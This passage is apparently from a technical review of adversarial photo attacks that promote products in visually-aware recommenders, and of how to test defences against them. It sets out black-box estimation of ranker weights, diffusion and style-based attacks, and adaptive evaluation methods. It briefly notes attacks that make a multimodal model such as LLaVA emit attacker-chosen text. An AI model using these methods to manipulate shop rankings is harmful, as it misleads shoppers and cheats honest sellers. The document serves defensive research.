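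Newer attacks on recommenders have not been tested against this kind of defence. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked VBPR, DVBPR and AMR with product photos altered by an image generator, but included no denoiser or detector. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes an attack that alters the pictures and text of a listing. Its tests covered one filter for user histories and two for text, but none for pictures. The promotion score for top-20 lists was 0.72 or 0.73 without a filter, depending on the set-up, and at least 0.63 with one.

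*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026), a defence from May 2026, trains the ranker and leaves the photo unchanged. It extends the idea behind AMR to recommenders that use both photos and text, altering the features of both during training. The researchers found that the two changes often served different groups of users, which weakened the practice attack, so they push both in a common direction. They write that existing defences do not address sellers who alter a listing after training, although both denoisers do this for photos. Like AMR, their method trains only against feature changes of limited size.

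## Attackers without model access, and changes beyond small pixel noise

A defence trained on small pixel changes covers only those changes. If an extractor hardened at a budget of 4 kept its features unchanged for every change of up to 4 per pixel value, that protection would hold however much the attacker knew, but it would not cover a change of 20, a new background or a different style of photo. Sellers can also attack with less inside access than Liu and Larson's insider had. In one experiment, an attacker who saw only the top 1% of each ranking got products into the top-20 lists of about 1.6% of users.

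### Estimating the ranker's weights from outside

That experiment comes from *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, which also introduced the sign attack that Merra and colleagues used against their denoiser. In the sign attack, the attacker can read the whole model. At each step, the attacker works out whether raising each pixel value would raise the item's score for a chosen user, and moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that helps:

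$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial p^t}\right)$$

Here $p^t$ is the photo after $t$ steps, $s$ is the score, and $\epsilon$ is at most 1 on the 0–255 scale. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 steps because an unnatural texture then began to show in plain backgrounds. A pixel value could therefore change by up to 20, five times the maximum change used to harden the Bari group's extractors.

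Few sellers can read a shop's ranker. The black-box version assumes that the seller knows the extractor, which is often public, but nothing about the ranker. By the chain rule, the effect of the pixels on the score is

$$\nabla_p s = J^{\top} w$$

The matrix $J$ holds the effect of each pixel value on each feature, and the seller can compute it on their own computer. The vector $w$ holds the effect of each feature on the score. To estimate $w$, the seller uploads versions of the photo with small random changes, notes the score after each, and solves linear equations for the weights that explain the differences in score.

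Suppose there are two features. One upload changes them by (0.1, 0) and raises the score by 0.02, so the first feature has a weight of 0.2. Another changes them by (0.1, 0.1) and raises the score by 0.05, so the second has a weight of 0.3. From the second upload alone, the seller could not determine the two weights separately. The smallest pair of weights that fits is (0.25, 0.25), which is wrong but has roughly the same direction as the true weights.

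In VBPR, these weights are $w_u$, the same visual weights that determine how far a photo's features must move for the item to enter a user's list. They don't depend on the item, so a seller could estimate them once and use them for many listings, although Cohen and colleagues re-estimated them at every step.

An exact solution for ResNet-50 needs 2,048 uploads per step. Cohen and colleagues mostly used 32 or 64 and took the smallest weights that fitted. This worked better than the exact solution, which failed to promote anything. They blame overfitting to one random set of photos. For VBPR, rounding may be a better explanation. Its score is linear in the features, so exact scores would give exact weights, but the failed attempts appear to have used ranks, and solving thousands of equations exactly can magnify the errors that ranks introduce.

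### Scores, ranks or only the top of the list

Most shops show an ordered list without scores, so the attacker can replace the score with $1-r/N$, where $r$ is the item's position among $N$ items. The scale doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the sign of the result.

The attack is harder when a shop shows only the top 1% of the ranking, because the promoted item usually doesn't appear there. The attacker then creates an account with the target user's purchase history plus one product similar to the promoted item. The added product and some preliminary changes to the photo bring the item into the visible part of that account's list. The attacker estimates the weights there and subtracts the extra product's influence.

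Cohen and colleagues tested VBPR and DeepStyle, a related ranker that also uses product categories, with ResNet-50 features. They used two Amazon data sets, one for clothing, shoes and jewellery (127,055 users and 455,412 items) and one for electronics (176,607 users and 224,852 items). Photos improved VBPR's ranking accuracy by 23% for clothing but only 2% for electronics.

They drew 100 random pairs, each with a user and a product to promote. The attacker knew the user's purchase history, copied it into a new account, and attacked that account. The black-box attacks used 20 steps with 32 uploads each, or 640 uploads per product. The table gives the share of pairs in which the product reached the user's top 20. Without an attack, this share would be close to zero.

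| What the attacker sees | Clothing: VBPR | Clothing: DeepStyle | Electronics: VBPR | Electronics: DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Scores | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| Full ranking | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

Ranks were about as useful to the attacker as scores, so a shop gains almost nothing by hiding its scores. Shops where photos seem unimportant can also be vulnerable. Photos barely improved VBPR's recommendations for electronics, yet the black-box attacks still succeeded for more than a quarter of the pairs. A ranker can give a feature enough weight for an attacker to exploit even when the feature adds little accuracy.

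For VBPR on electronics, an attacker who saw only the top 1% of the ranking succeeded almost twice as often as one who saw all of it. This is hard to believe, because seeing less should not help, and the paper doesn't explain it. The figures for partial rankings are therefore less certain than the others.

A low starting rank gave products little protection. An attacker who could make 64 uploads per step and see the full ranking moved even products that began below 100,000th place to the top of most target users' lists within 20 steps.

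### From one user to the whole shop

A seller who knows one person's purchases can reach only that person this way. To try to reach a group, such as everyone who had bought a particular shoe, Cohen and colleagues created an account with that shoe as its only purchase and attacked the account. To reach all the shop's customers, they created 200 accounts with one random purchase each.

Raising the item's score for each of the 200 accounts in turn failed, because a change that helped with one account hurt with many others. The attackers had more success when they sorted the accounts by the item's current score before each step and targeted the one a quarter of the way down the list. This focused the attack on people who were already fairly likely to see the item.

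This attack reached around 1.6% of users with only the top 1% of the ranking visible, which is about 2,000 people in the clothing data. An item placed at random would reach the top 20 for about six users. The estimate comes from a sample of 1,000 users and 100 promoted items. The attack on a group had a higher hit ratio, and the attack on a known individual was the most effective.

All these attacks need query access, meaning the shop must process each new photo and then show the attacker the updated ranking. To reach a hit ratio of about 0.5 against known individuals, the attacker needed either 512 uploads (eight steps of 64) or 240 (15 steps of 16). If a shop updated its rankings once a day and a seller had one listing, 240 uploads would take eight months. Limiting photo changes would therefore slow the attack without much trouble for honest sellers. A seller with many listings could avoid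 this delay by sharing the estimates across listings, at least with VBPR.

Cohen and colleagues tested no defence in their 2020 preprint. A hardened extractor might reduce how far each pixel change moves the features. It might also keep the small random variations from changing the item's rank enough for the attacker to learn from them. Neither effect has been measured for this attack.

### Pictures from an image generator

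Cohen and colleagues added noise directly to a photo. Later attacks use image generators to make changes that look more natural. In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. They hid the attack in the noise and steered the model to keep its output close to the original photo.

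Chen and colleagues' attacker knows the extractor but not the ranker, and moves the photo's features towards those of a popular product, as Liu and Larson's expert does. But Chen and colleagues first group similar-looking photos and then copy the most popular item in the same group, so the features don't have to move as far.

They promoted products with fewer than 20 interactions in two small Amazon data sets, one of 1,480 beauty products and the other of 1,009 baby products. The table shows their exposure rates and includes Liu and Larson's expert attack at a budget of 32 for comparison.

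| Data set | Ranker | Top 5: no attack | Top 5: expert | Top 5: diffusion | Top 20: no attack | Top 20: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | VBPR | 0.0095 | 0.0091 | 0.0149 | 0.0670 | 0.0674 |
| | DVBPR | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0639 | 0.0667 |
| | AMR | 0.0183 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 | 0.0651 | 0.0657 |
| Baby | VBPR | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0187 | 0.0677 | 0.0697 |
| | DVBPR | 0.0170 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0661 | 0.0696 |
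| | AMR | 0.0157 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0710 | 0.0723 |

The largest gain in exposure was 57%, for VBPR's top-five lists of beauty products. In the same test, exposure in the top ten rose by only 1%, so the attack mostly moved products up a few places in lists where they already appeared. Across both data sets and three list lengths, 16 of the 18 gains were below 8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack reveals the real vulnerability of these recommenders, which is a strong claim for gains of this size.

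The expert attack did even worse here, although it had raised VBPR's hit ratio almost ninefold in Liu and Larson's test on Amazon men's clothing. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues removed all products with fewer than ten interactions, which lets VBPR rank the rest largely by their sales records. This filtering can't explain the small changes in DVBPR, whose score depends on the photo alone. Either the altered photos' features weren't close enough to those of the popular products, or the popular products didn't rank very high in DVBPR.

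Chen and colleagues judged image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares an image network's features for two sets of pictures. They report better quality than for the expert attack, whose distortions are easy to see at a budget of 32. But the measure describes a whole set of pictures and doesn't establish whether a shopper would notice a change in one of them. Attack gains were small against AMR, the only ranker in the test with a built-in defence, but they were also small against most of the others, so the results don't clearly show that AMR's defensive training helped.

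### Borrowed styles and other people's purchases

An attacker can also change a photo's visual style. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed an attack that transfers the style of popular products' photos to the photo of a product the seller wants to promote. Ling and colleagues proposed AUV-Fusion, which learns users' tastes from purchase histories and uses them to steer an image generator. They compared it with Yang and colleagues' attack and with both of Liu and Larson's attacks.

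The AUV-Fusion attacker doesn't know the shop's ranker or extractor, and uses a public image network as a substitute. If the shop uses a similar public network, this lack of knowledge limits the attacker less than it seems to. The attacker does see the purchase histories of 10% of users, about 3,400 people in the Amazon men's clothing data. Public reviews could reveal some of these histories, but an ordinary seller would rarely have all of them.

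Ling and colleagues attacked the ten products with the fewest interactions. The table gives the average share of users who had such a product in their top five recommendations on Amazon men's clothing.

| Ranker | Expert | Insider | Style transfer | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.24% | 2.05% |
| DVBPR | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| AMR | 0.18% | 0.37% | 0.49% | 0.95% |

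AUV-Fusion did best with all three rankers, but on Tradesy its advantage over style transfer was small or absent. For VBPR's top-20 lists, both attacks reached 1.37% of users. The insider attack's low figures don't contradict the 27% that Liu and Larson reported for VBPR on the same data, because Ling and colleagues ran every attack in a black-box setting, where the "insider" presumably lacked the real user vectors.

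The comparison has no figures for the original photos, so the actual promotion is hard to judge. Before any attack, Liu and Larson's new items reached the top five for 0.17% of users in VBPR and 0.10% in DVBPR. If the ten products started at similar levels, AUV-Fusion raised their exposure about twelvefold in VBPR and hardly at all in DVBPR.

Two further tests raise doubts about the source of AUV-Fusion's gain. When Ling and colleagues passed the photos through the image generator without the adversarial change, the products still reached 0.82% of VBPR's users, 40% of the full attack's result. Either these products already ranked well, or redrawing the photos was enough to promote them. In the other test, they trained the attack on Tradesy and used it on Amazon without any Amazon purchase histories. It still reached 1.88% of users, compared with 2.05% with the histories, so the histories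 added very little. Style transfer also lost nothing when moved from Tradesy to Amazon, reaching 0.29% of users.

To judge image quality, Ling and colleagues showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of photos, each for five seconds, and asked them to pick the original. The volunteers had more trouble telling AUV-Fusion's photos from the originals than they did with the other attacks' photos. The test is demanding in one respect, because shoppers never see the original beside the altered photo. AMR was the only defence in the comparison. Its users saw the promoted products less often than VBPR's users did under AUV-Fusion, but more often under the other three attacks. Without figures for the original photos, we can't tell how much of either difference comes from AMR's training.

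### When a photo is simply better

Invisible noise is easy to classify as manipulation. Shoppers see the same sandal before and after, so nothing they care about can explain its higher rank. A visible change is harder to classify because it may also make the product more attractive. If a brighter photo shows the buckle more clearly, the sandal may rise because more people would want it, and recommenders use photos to capture this kind of appeal.

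The seller's method doesn't separate legitimate marketing from manipulation. Trying several photos and keeping the one that ranks best is ordinary marketing. The black-box attack automates the same process, with random pixel changes in place of new camera angles. A seller could also take 50 photos of a sandal, run them through a public extractor, and upload the one whose features are closest to a bestseller's. The photo would be unaltered, but the seller would have chosen it for its effect on the recommender. Using an image generator isn't proof of manipulation either, since a seller may only want to tidy up the background.

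A shop also cannot rely on the similarity measures in these studies. They all compare an altered photo with its original, but for a new listing the shop has only the photo the seller uploaded.

Cohen and colleagues tried replacing a product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, which would mislead shoppers. The products rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top of a list. Products often did reach the top when noise was added to their own photos. A rule that photos must show the actual item would therefore stop the less effective attack but not the more effective one.

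Hardening aims to keep features stable under changes that people can't see. It doesn't cover visible changes, because an extractor that ignored those too couldn't tell one sandal from another. For visible changes, a shop needs rules about content, such as a ban on showing other products or adding slogans. Such a ban would cover Liu and Larson's edited photos.

Slogans could matter more in shopping assistants built on multimodal language models, which process pictures and text together. Such a model may be able to read a line like "match your jeans" and treat it as information about the product, whereas VBPR receives it only as part of the image features. Hardened CLIP encoders stopped small pixel changes from making LLaVA produce sentences chosen by an attacker, but they were not trained to resist legible text in an image.

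When the rules don't make clear whether a new photo is acceptable, sales can help the shop decide. If the photo puts a sandal in front of many more people and they buy it about as often as the products listed beside it, the shop has little reason to object. If they hardly ever buy it, the photo probably does more to raise the sandal's ranking than to attract shoppers. The shop gets this evidence only after the sandal has had the extra exposure.

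## How to test whether a defended recommender resists item promotion

In a convincing test, an attacker who knows about the defence tries to get a product into more users' recommendation lists, and the tester counts how many lists include it. Most guidance on testing defences is for image classifiers, so some steps have to change for ranked lists.

The guidance exists because many defences looked strong until someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) bypassed all thirteen of the newer defences it examined. The developers of nearly all thirteen had already tested them with attacks designed for those defences. By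 2025, attacks of this kind had bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

### Describe the attacker first

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without such a description, a claim that a defence works is often impossible to disprove. A recommender test also has to specify when the attack happens.

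The attacker's goal should be precise enough to test, so it should specify the list length, the users and the products, as in "Put one new sandal into the top-20 lists of as many users as possible." Researchers should choose the list length before they see any results, because a defence may keep an item out of the top five but not the top 50.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Users' taste vectors fail the second condition, because Cohen and colleagues estimated a ranker's weights from its rankings alone in a black-box attack. A new random choice by the shop for each upload can count as a secret, but sellers can upload the same photo repeatedly. If an altered photo works for one random choice in ten, ten uploads give the seller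 a 65% chance of at least one success. Testers should therefore state how many uploads the attacker gets.

The main attacker capability to specify is the pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel value can change. A successful attack that changes pixels by 32 does not disprove a claim of resistance to changes of up to 4, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but one that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

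Researchers can start with a test-time attack, then retrain the ranker on the altered photos in a separate experiment, as a shop eventually would.

The main test should give the attacker full access, because a defence that survives it will also survive attackers who know less. A shop should still test weaker attackers separately, because a defence that fails against an insider may be worth having if it stops ordinary sellers.

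### Aim the attack at the lists

In a defended recommender, the photo $x$ may first pass through a cleaning step $g$, then the extractor $\Phi$, and then the ranker. For VBPR, the score for user $u$ is

$$s_u(x)=a_u+w_u^{\top}\Phi(g(x))$$

where $a_u$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the photo. Let $c_u$ be the score of the twentieth-best other item for that user. The attacker wants to raise the share of users for whom $s_u(x+\delta)$ exceeds $c_u$.

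An attacker can't optimise this share directly with gradients. A tiny change to the photo usually doesn't put the item on any new lists, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack needs a smooth substitute loss, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations use a bad one. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the optimiser finds the best possible solution.

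A user's total or average score is inconsistent in this sense. Suppose every user needs a rise of 1.0 to see the item. A photo that raises the score by 0.9 for everyone has a higher average than one that raises it by 2.0 for a third of the users, but only the latter gets onto any lists. An objective that follows the lists more closely is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_u(x+\delta)-c_u}{\tau}\right)$$

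where $\sigma$ maps each user's margin to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply that value changes at the cut-off. With a small $\tau$ the sum nearly counts lists, but users far from the cut-off barely affect the gradient. For a user whose score is 1.0 too low, the slope is about 0.2 when $\tau=1$ and 0.0005 when $\tau=0.1$. The attack can start with a large $\tau$ and reduce it. Liu and Larson's insider objectives don't use the cut-offs, so an attack of this kind might beat theirs.

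The tester can use PGD as the optimiser, with the new objective in place of the label loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points, and the tester should keep the photo that enters the most lists. The attack must also still work after the photo is saved as an ordinary image file. Liu and Larson round their altered photos to 8-bit values before measuring the result, since rounding can undo part of an attack.

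### Why replayed photos make a defence look better

The simplest test of a new defence reuses photos that an attacker tuned to the undefended system. An adaptive attack instead uses the defence itself to make new photos, so they are tuned to the system being tested.

In an invented example, a photo has two pixel values, and an attacker may change each by 1. In the undefended recommender, raising the first value by 1 adds 3 to the item's score, and raising the second by 1 subtracts 1. The best attack raises the first and lowers the second, which adds 4 to the score. The shop then installs a denoiser, after which raising the first value adds 1 and raising the second adds 2. The same attack now changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1, so the defence seems to have stopped it. But an attacker who knows about the denoiser can raise both values and add 3 to the score.

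Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and say that resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum. The published tests of both VBPR denoisers meet only that minimum. Replayed photos can still help check the adaptive attack. If a replayed photo promotes an item further than the adaptive attack's new photo does, that attack needs more work.

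The attack has to change with the defence:

| Defence | What the attack has to include |
|---|---|
| Hardened extractor | Gradients from the hardened network, not the ordinary one |
| Ranker trained against altered features | The new ranker's scores and cut-offs, with changes to pixels instead of features |
| Denoiser | The denoiser, treated as the first layers of the extractor |
| Compression or rounding | The real processing, with an approximate slope |
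| Random resizing | An average over many random sizes |
| Detector | A condition that the photo escapes the flag |

Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence at once and adding extra terms only when a simpler attack fails. The tester could first optimise the ranking alone and check how many photos the detector flags. If it flags most of them, the tester can add a term that penalises photos exceeding the detector's threshold. Liu and Larson expect attackers who know about an upload filter to get round it with a new loss function.

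An attacker can also alter a photo so that its internal features match those of an unaltered photo, which Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors. Liu and Larson's expert attack already does this with the photo of a popular product. To evade a detector as well, the attacker could copy a popular product whose photo passes the detector easily.

Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they conclude that finding the right attack cannot be automated. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed.

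### Defences that hide the gradient

Most strong attacks follow gradients, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless. But the altered photos that would promote the item still exist, and another method may find them. When the gradient is useless because of the defence's design, Athalye and colleagues call the effect obfuscated gradients. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined.

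For example, suppose a shop rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the slope at 110 is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. But 112 becomes 128, so raising a pixel from 110 to 112 in the uploaded photo raises it by 32 in the photo that reaches the extractor. The attacker only has to find the pixels where this happens.

To attack such a step, Athalye and colleagues run the real processing forwards but pretend on the way back that it changed nothing:

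$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Here $f$ stands for everything after the cleaning step, and $\hat x$ is the current photo. The approximation is reasonable because compression and cleaning should leave a photo looking much the same. Each attack step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack often fails or becomes much weaker if the approximation also replaces the real processing in the forward pass. They call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

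Most neural denoisers have usable gradients, so an attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and the model together. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat the defence when the cleaning step is smooth. The U-Net denoiser for VBPR is an obvious target for this attack.

A random defence gives a different gradient each time, and a single sample can mislead the attacker. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to average over $n$ random choices $t_k$ of the transformation:

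$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x J(t_k(x))$$

Yin and colleagues' random resizing allows only 13 whole-number widths, so a test could include all 13 at each step, along with several padding positions if those vary too. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice and confirming that the attack succeeds. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty.

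Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes a picture through a network many times, as some generative cleaners do. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the problem using variables that bypass the repeated steps.

In their study, the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained with PGD showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not disprove its claimed accuracy. An adversarially trained extractor is therefore less likely than a cleaning step to look robust only because a gradient attack failed. These findings do not show whether the extractor protects a ranking.

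### Signs that the attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is not working properly:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack
- an attack without access to the model beats one with full access
- random noise succeeds where the attack fails
- a larger budget doesn't help
- an unlimited budget doesn't bring full success

In a recommender, the attack's objective can produce the same signs even when no gradients are hidden. On Tradesy, Liu and Larson's one-step label attack promoted items in VBPR, while the 20-step version slightly lowered their hit ratio. The extra steps may have brought the images closer to the target label at the expense of the items' rank. Liu and Larson's expert attack on AlexRank also did worse at larger budgets on Tradesy, where the hit ratio fell from 0.0054 with the original photos to 0.0020 at a budget of 4 and zero at 8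 and above. This may be because each item came to resemble a coat that few users wanted.

When attack success is plotted against the attacker's budget, the curve for a recommender may level off below 100%. An attack on a classifier should always succeed with an unlimited budget, because the attacker can swap in a picture of something else. But a recommender's users have different tastes, so perhaps no photo would put the item on everyone's list, and a photo may not make up for a missing sales record.

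Researchers can estimate how far a new photo could promote an item by giving the item every other photo in the catalogue in turn. If an attack that can change the photo without limit does worse than the best borrowed photo, the attack is flawed. Researchers can also attack one user at a time, which removes the conflict between users' tastes. Success should then approach 100% unless the photo has too little weight in the recommender's score.

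In Liu and Larson's insider attack on VBPR, raising the budget from 4 to 32 added little on Amazon men's clothing, and on Tradesy the hit ratio rose only from 0.073 to 0.084. Without knowing the ceiling, the most that any photo could achieve, we can't tell whether the attack reached it or stopped too early, since Liu and Larson limited the attack to ten passes to save time. Running twice as many passes would help to show which happened. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same check for any attack, and say that gradient attacks on images at a budget of 8 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps.

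At least one attack should avoid gradients. SPSA, for instance, estimates how to change a photo from the scores of randomly altered copies, and Carlini and colleagues credit it with breaking many defences. Cohen and colleagues' black-box attack doesn't meet this requirement because it uses the extractor's gradients. Gradient-free attacks suit this setting because they can directly optimise the number of recommendation lists that include the promoted item, but as of 2019 they did poorly against randomised defences.

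Some researchers try to prove that a defence works instead of attacking it. Carlini and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, such a proof usually covers only the pictures it was calculated for. A shop could run the calculation on each uploaded photo. If the seller stayed within the budget, a proven limit on the feature shift would also cover the honest original, so the shop could work out the most that any alteration had gained. This is hard to do for large networks, and the proven limits were small when Carlini and colleagues wrote.

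### What the newer guidance adds

AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks behind the public leaderboard RobustBench, is now the standard tool for testing image classifiers (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. That paper still refers to the 2019 checklist.

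All four attacks in AutoAttack are designed to change the label, so a good AutoAttack result for an extractor is evidence about its classifier, not about a shop's rankings. But researchers could reuse the optimisers. The PGD versions can maximise the list objective above, the boundary attack can search for the smallest change that puts an item on a user's list, and Square Attack can use the number of lists that include the item as its score.

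Some defences may have no leaderboard result. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that public leaderboards excluded defences with steps that are random or have no usable gradient, because these defences were hard to test reliably. That rule would exclude both random resizing and JPEG compression.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still warns against old mistakes such as too few attack steps, badly chosen step sizes and a loss that doesn't match the attacker's goal. Testing a ranking with a label loss is one such mismatch. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how much results depend on the attack's settings. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, says that lax testing has often held back progress even on small pixel changes.

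### Controls

An experiment that retrains the ranker on altered photos also needs rankers retrained on the original photos, because training starts from random numbers and results vary between runs. In an invented example, the average list contains 0.38, 0.45, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.44 sandals in five runs with the original photos, and 0.47, 0.55, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.46 in five runs with altered photos. The averages are 0.44 and 0.50, a rise of 14%. A researcher who ran each condition once could have found anything from a fall of 12% (from 0.52 to 0.46) to a rise of 47% (from 0.38 to 0.56).

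Some clean runs should put unaltered photos through all the software used in the attack, including the steps that save and reload photos and extract their features. This would catch the kind of mismatch that may have affected Anelli and colleagues' baselines. The ranker should be trained several times for test-time attacks too, because a single training run may happen to give an exploitable feature a large weight.

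Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of its effect depends on the direction of the change. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) cites an experiment that changed the learned parameters of a BPR ranker. Adversarial changes lowered ranking quality by 21.2%, compared with 1.6% for random changes. For photos, researchers can randomly add or subtract the maximum change allowed in the attack at each pixel value. They can also move the feature vector as far as the attack did, but in a random direction. If this random move promotes the item just as far, the attack's direction made no difference.

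The control is the average result over many noisy photos. Picking the best of 10,000 noisy photos is a weak attack, so if it beats the main attack, the main attack needs fixing.

A defended recommender also needs its own baseline with original photos, because a new extractor or denoiser changes item rankings even when no photo has been altered. Every comparison therefore needs four results, because the undefended and defended recommenders must each be tested with original and altered photos.

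The same experiment should measure how much the defense harms honest sellers and shoppers. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable. A shop should evaluate results for new items separately. A ranker that ignores photos resists every altered photo, but it also loses information that helps it recommend new products. For a detector, researchers should report how many honest photos it flags at each threshold.

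### Two shifts, four users and a small baseline

Suppose a new sandal scores 1.0 for a user, and an item needs more than 2.0 to enter that user's top 20. An attack that adds 0.9 raises the sandal's score to 1.9, which is a large prediction shift, but the user still doesn't see the sandal. An attack that adds 1.1 raises the score to 2.1, which puts the sandal on the list.

Suppose four users all start with a score of 1.0 and have the same cut-off. The table shows how far the strongest attack raises each score.

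| System | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Mean shift | Lists entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 4 |
| Defence A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Defence B | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 1 |

Defence B is far better when measured by prediction shift, but defence A has the better hit ratio because it keeps the sandal off every list. However, defence A succeeds only narrowly for all four users, so a slightly larger attack budget could put the sandal on all their lists at once. Plotting the hit ratio over a range of budgets would reveal this weakness, which the hit ratio at a single budget does not show.

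A clean hit ratio near zero causes another problem. In a shop with 10,000 users, two other defences might give these results for a new item:

| System | Lists before attack | Lists after attack | Extra lists | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 500 | 490 | 50-fold |
| Defence C | 1 | 21 | 20 | 21-fold |
| Defence D | 100 | 300 | 200 | 3-fold |

The item gains places on a tenth as many extra lists under defence C as under defence D, but the relative increase is seven times as large. Merra and colleagues' ranking robustness ratio, which compares relative changes, would be 0.41 for defence C and 0.04 for defence D. Lower values are meant to be better, so the ratio would favour defence D. If the item had started on no lists, the relative change would be undefined.

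The absolute figures don't determine which defence is better either. With defence C, the recommender shows a legitimate new item to one user, while with defence D it shows the item to 100. A shop that wants to introduce new products might accept the extra promotion under defence D, but it can only decide this if the study reports every system's recommendation lists before and after the attack.

Each common measure leaves something out:

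| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Label success | Feature changes that keep the label, and whether the new label helps the item's rank |
| Feature shift | The direction of the change, and differences in scale between extractors |
| Prediction shift | Each user's cut-off, and differences in scale between rankers |
| Hit ratio | Near misses, and the item's position within the list |
| Rank change | Whether anyone sees the item, since a rise from 90,000th to 1,000th place outweighs one from 25th to 15th |

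The hit ratio should be the main result because it measures how often the item gets onto users' lists, which is the seller's goal. It would also be useful to report the smallest budget that puts the item on, say, 1% of users' lists, as this would show how close defence A is to failing.

### One product or a whole category

Liu and Larson alter one product at a time, so each user's cut-off stays the same. When an attacker alters a whole category, the altered products also compete with each other. If a shop has 150 sandals and each list has 20 places, the average sandal can appear on at most 13% of lists, however strong the attack is.

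A category total also does not show which products gained. An average of one extra sandal per list could mean that a single sandal reached every user, or that 100 sandals each reached another 1% of users. Only the first would greatly benefit one seller. Studies of categories should report results for each product and fix the list of attacked products before changing the extractor. Otherwise, a new extractor could seem to reduce sandals' exposure just by labeling fewer photos as sandals.

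The number of items limits how certain the results can be. Thousands of users don't make up for having only 20 altered photos, because they all respond to the same 20. Liu and Larson's study is a good model to follow. It used 1,000 items, and its significance tests compared each altered photo with its own original.

Researchers should also choose the strongest attack separately for each product, as Carlini and colleagues advise for individual images. Over a set of products $\mathcal{I}$ and attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the result is

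$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}H_i(a)$$

where $H_i(a)$ is the hit ratio of product $i$ under attack $a$. If one attack puts a sandal on 20% of lists but fails for a boot, and another does the reverse, each attack averages 10%. A seller would pick whichever works, so the result to report is 20%.

### The minimum to report

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, so meeting a minimum standard doesn't prove that a defence works. But meeting one does let other researchers look for mistakes, and published code and trained models help most. In the 2018 study of nine defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them.

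| Result | Minimum for a study of item promotion |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Goal, knowledge, pixel budget, number of uploads, timing and list length |
| Main outcome | Hit ratio with original and altered photos, for both the undefended and the defended system |
| Attacks | An adaptive attack on the ranking through the whole defence, a replayed attack and a gradient-free attack, with the best result for each product |
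| Attack checks | A curve over budgets with an estimated ceiling, the effect of doubling the steps, and random noise of equal size |
| Repeats | Several training runs on original photos and, if the ranker is retrained, on altered ones, with the variation between runs and between products |
| Clean cost | Recommendation quality for all items and for new items, and the share of honest photos flagged |
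| Supporting measures | Feature shift, prediction shift, rank change and label success |
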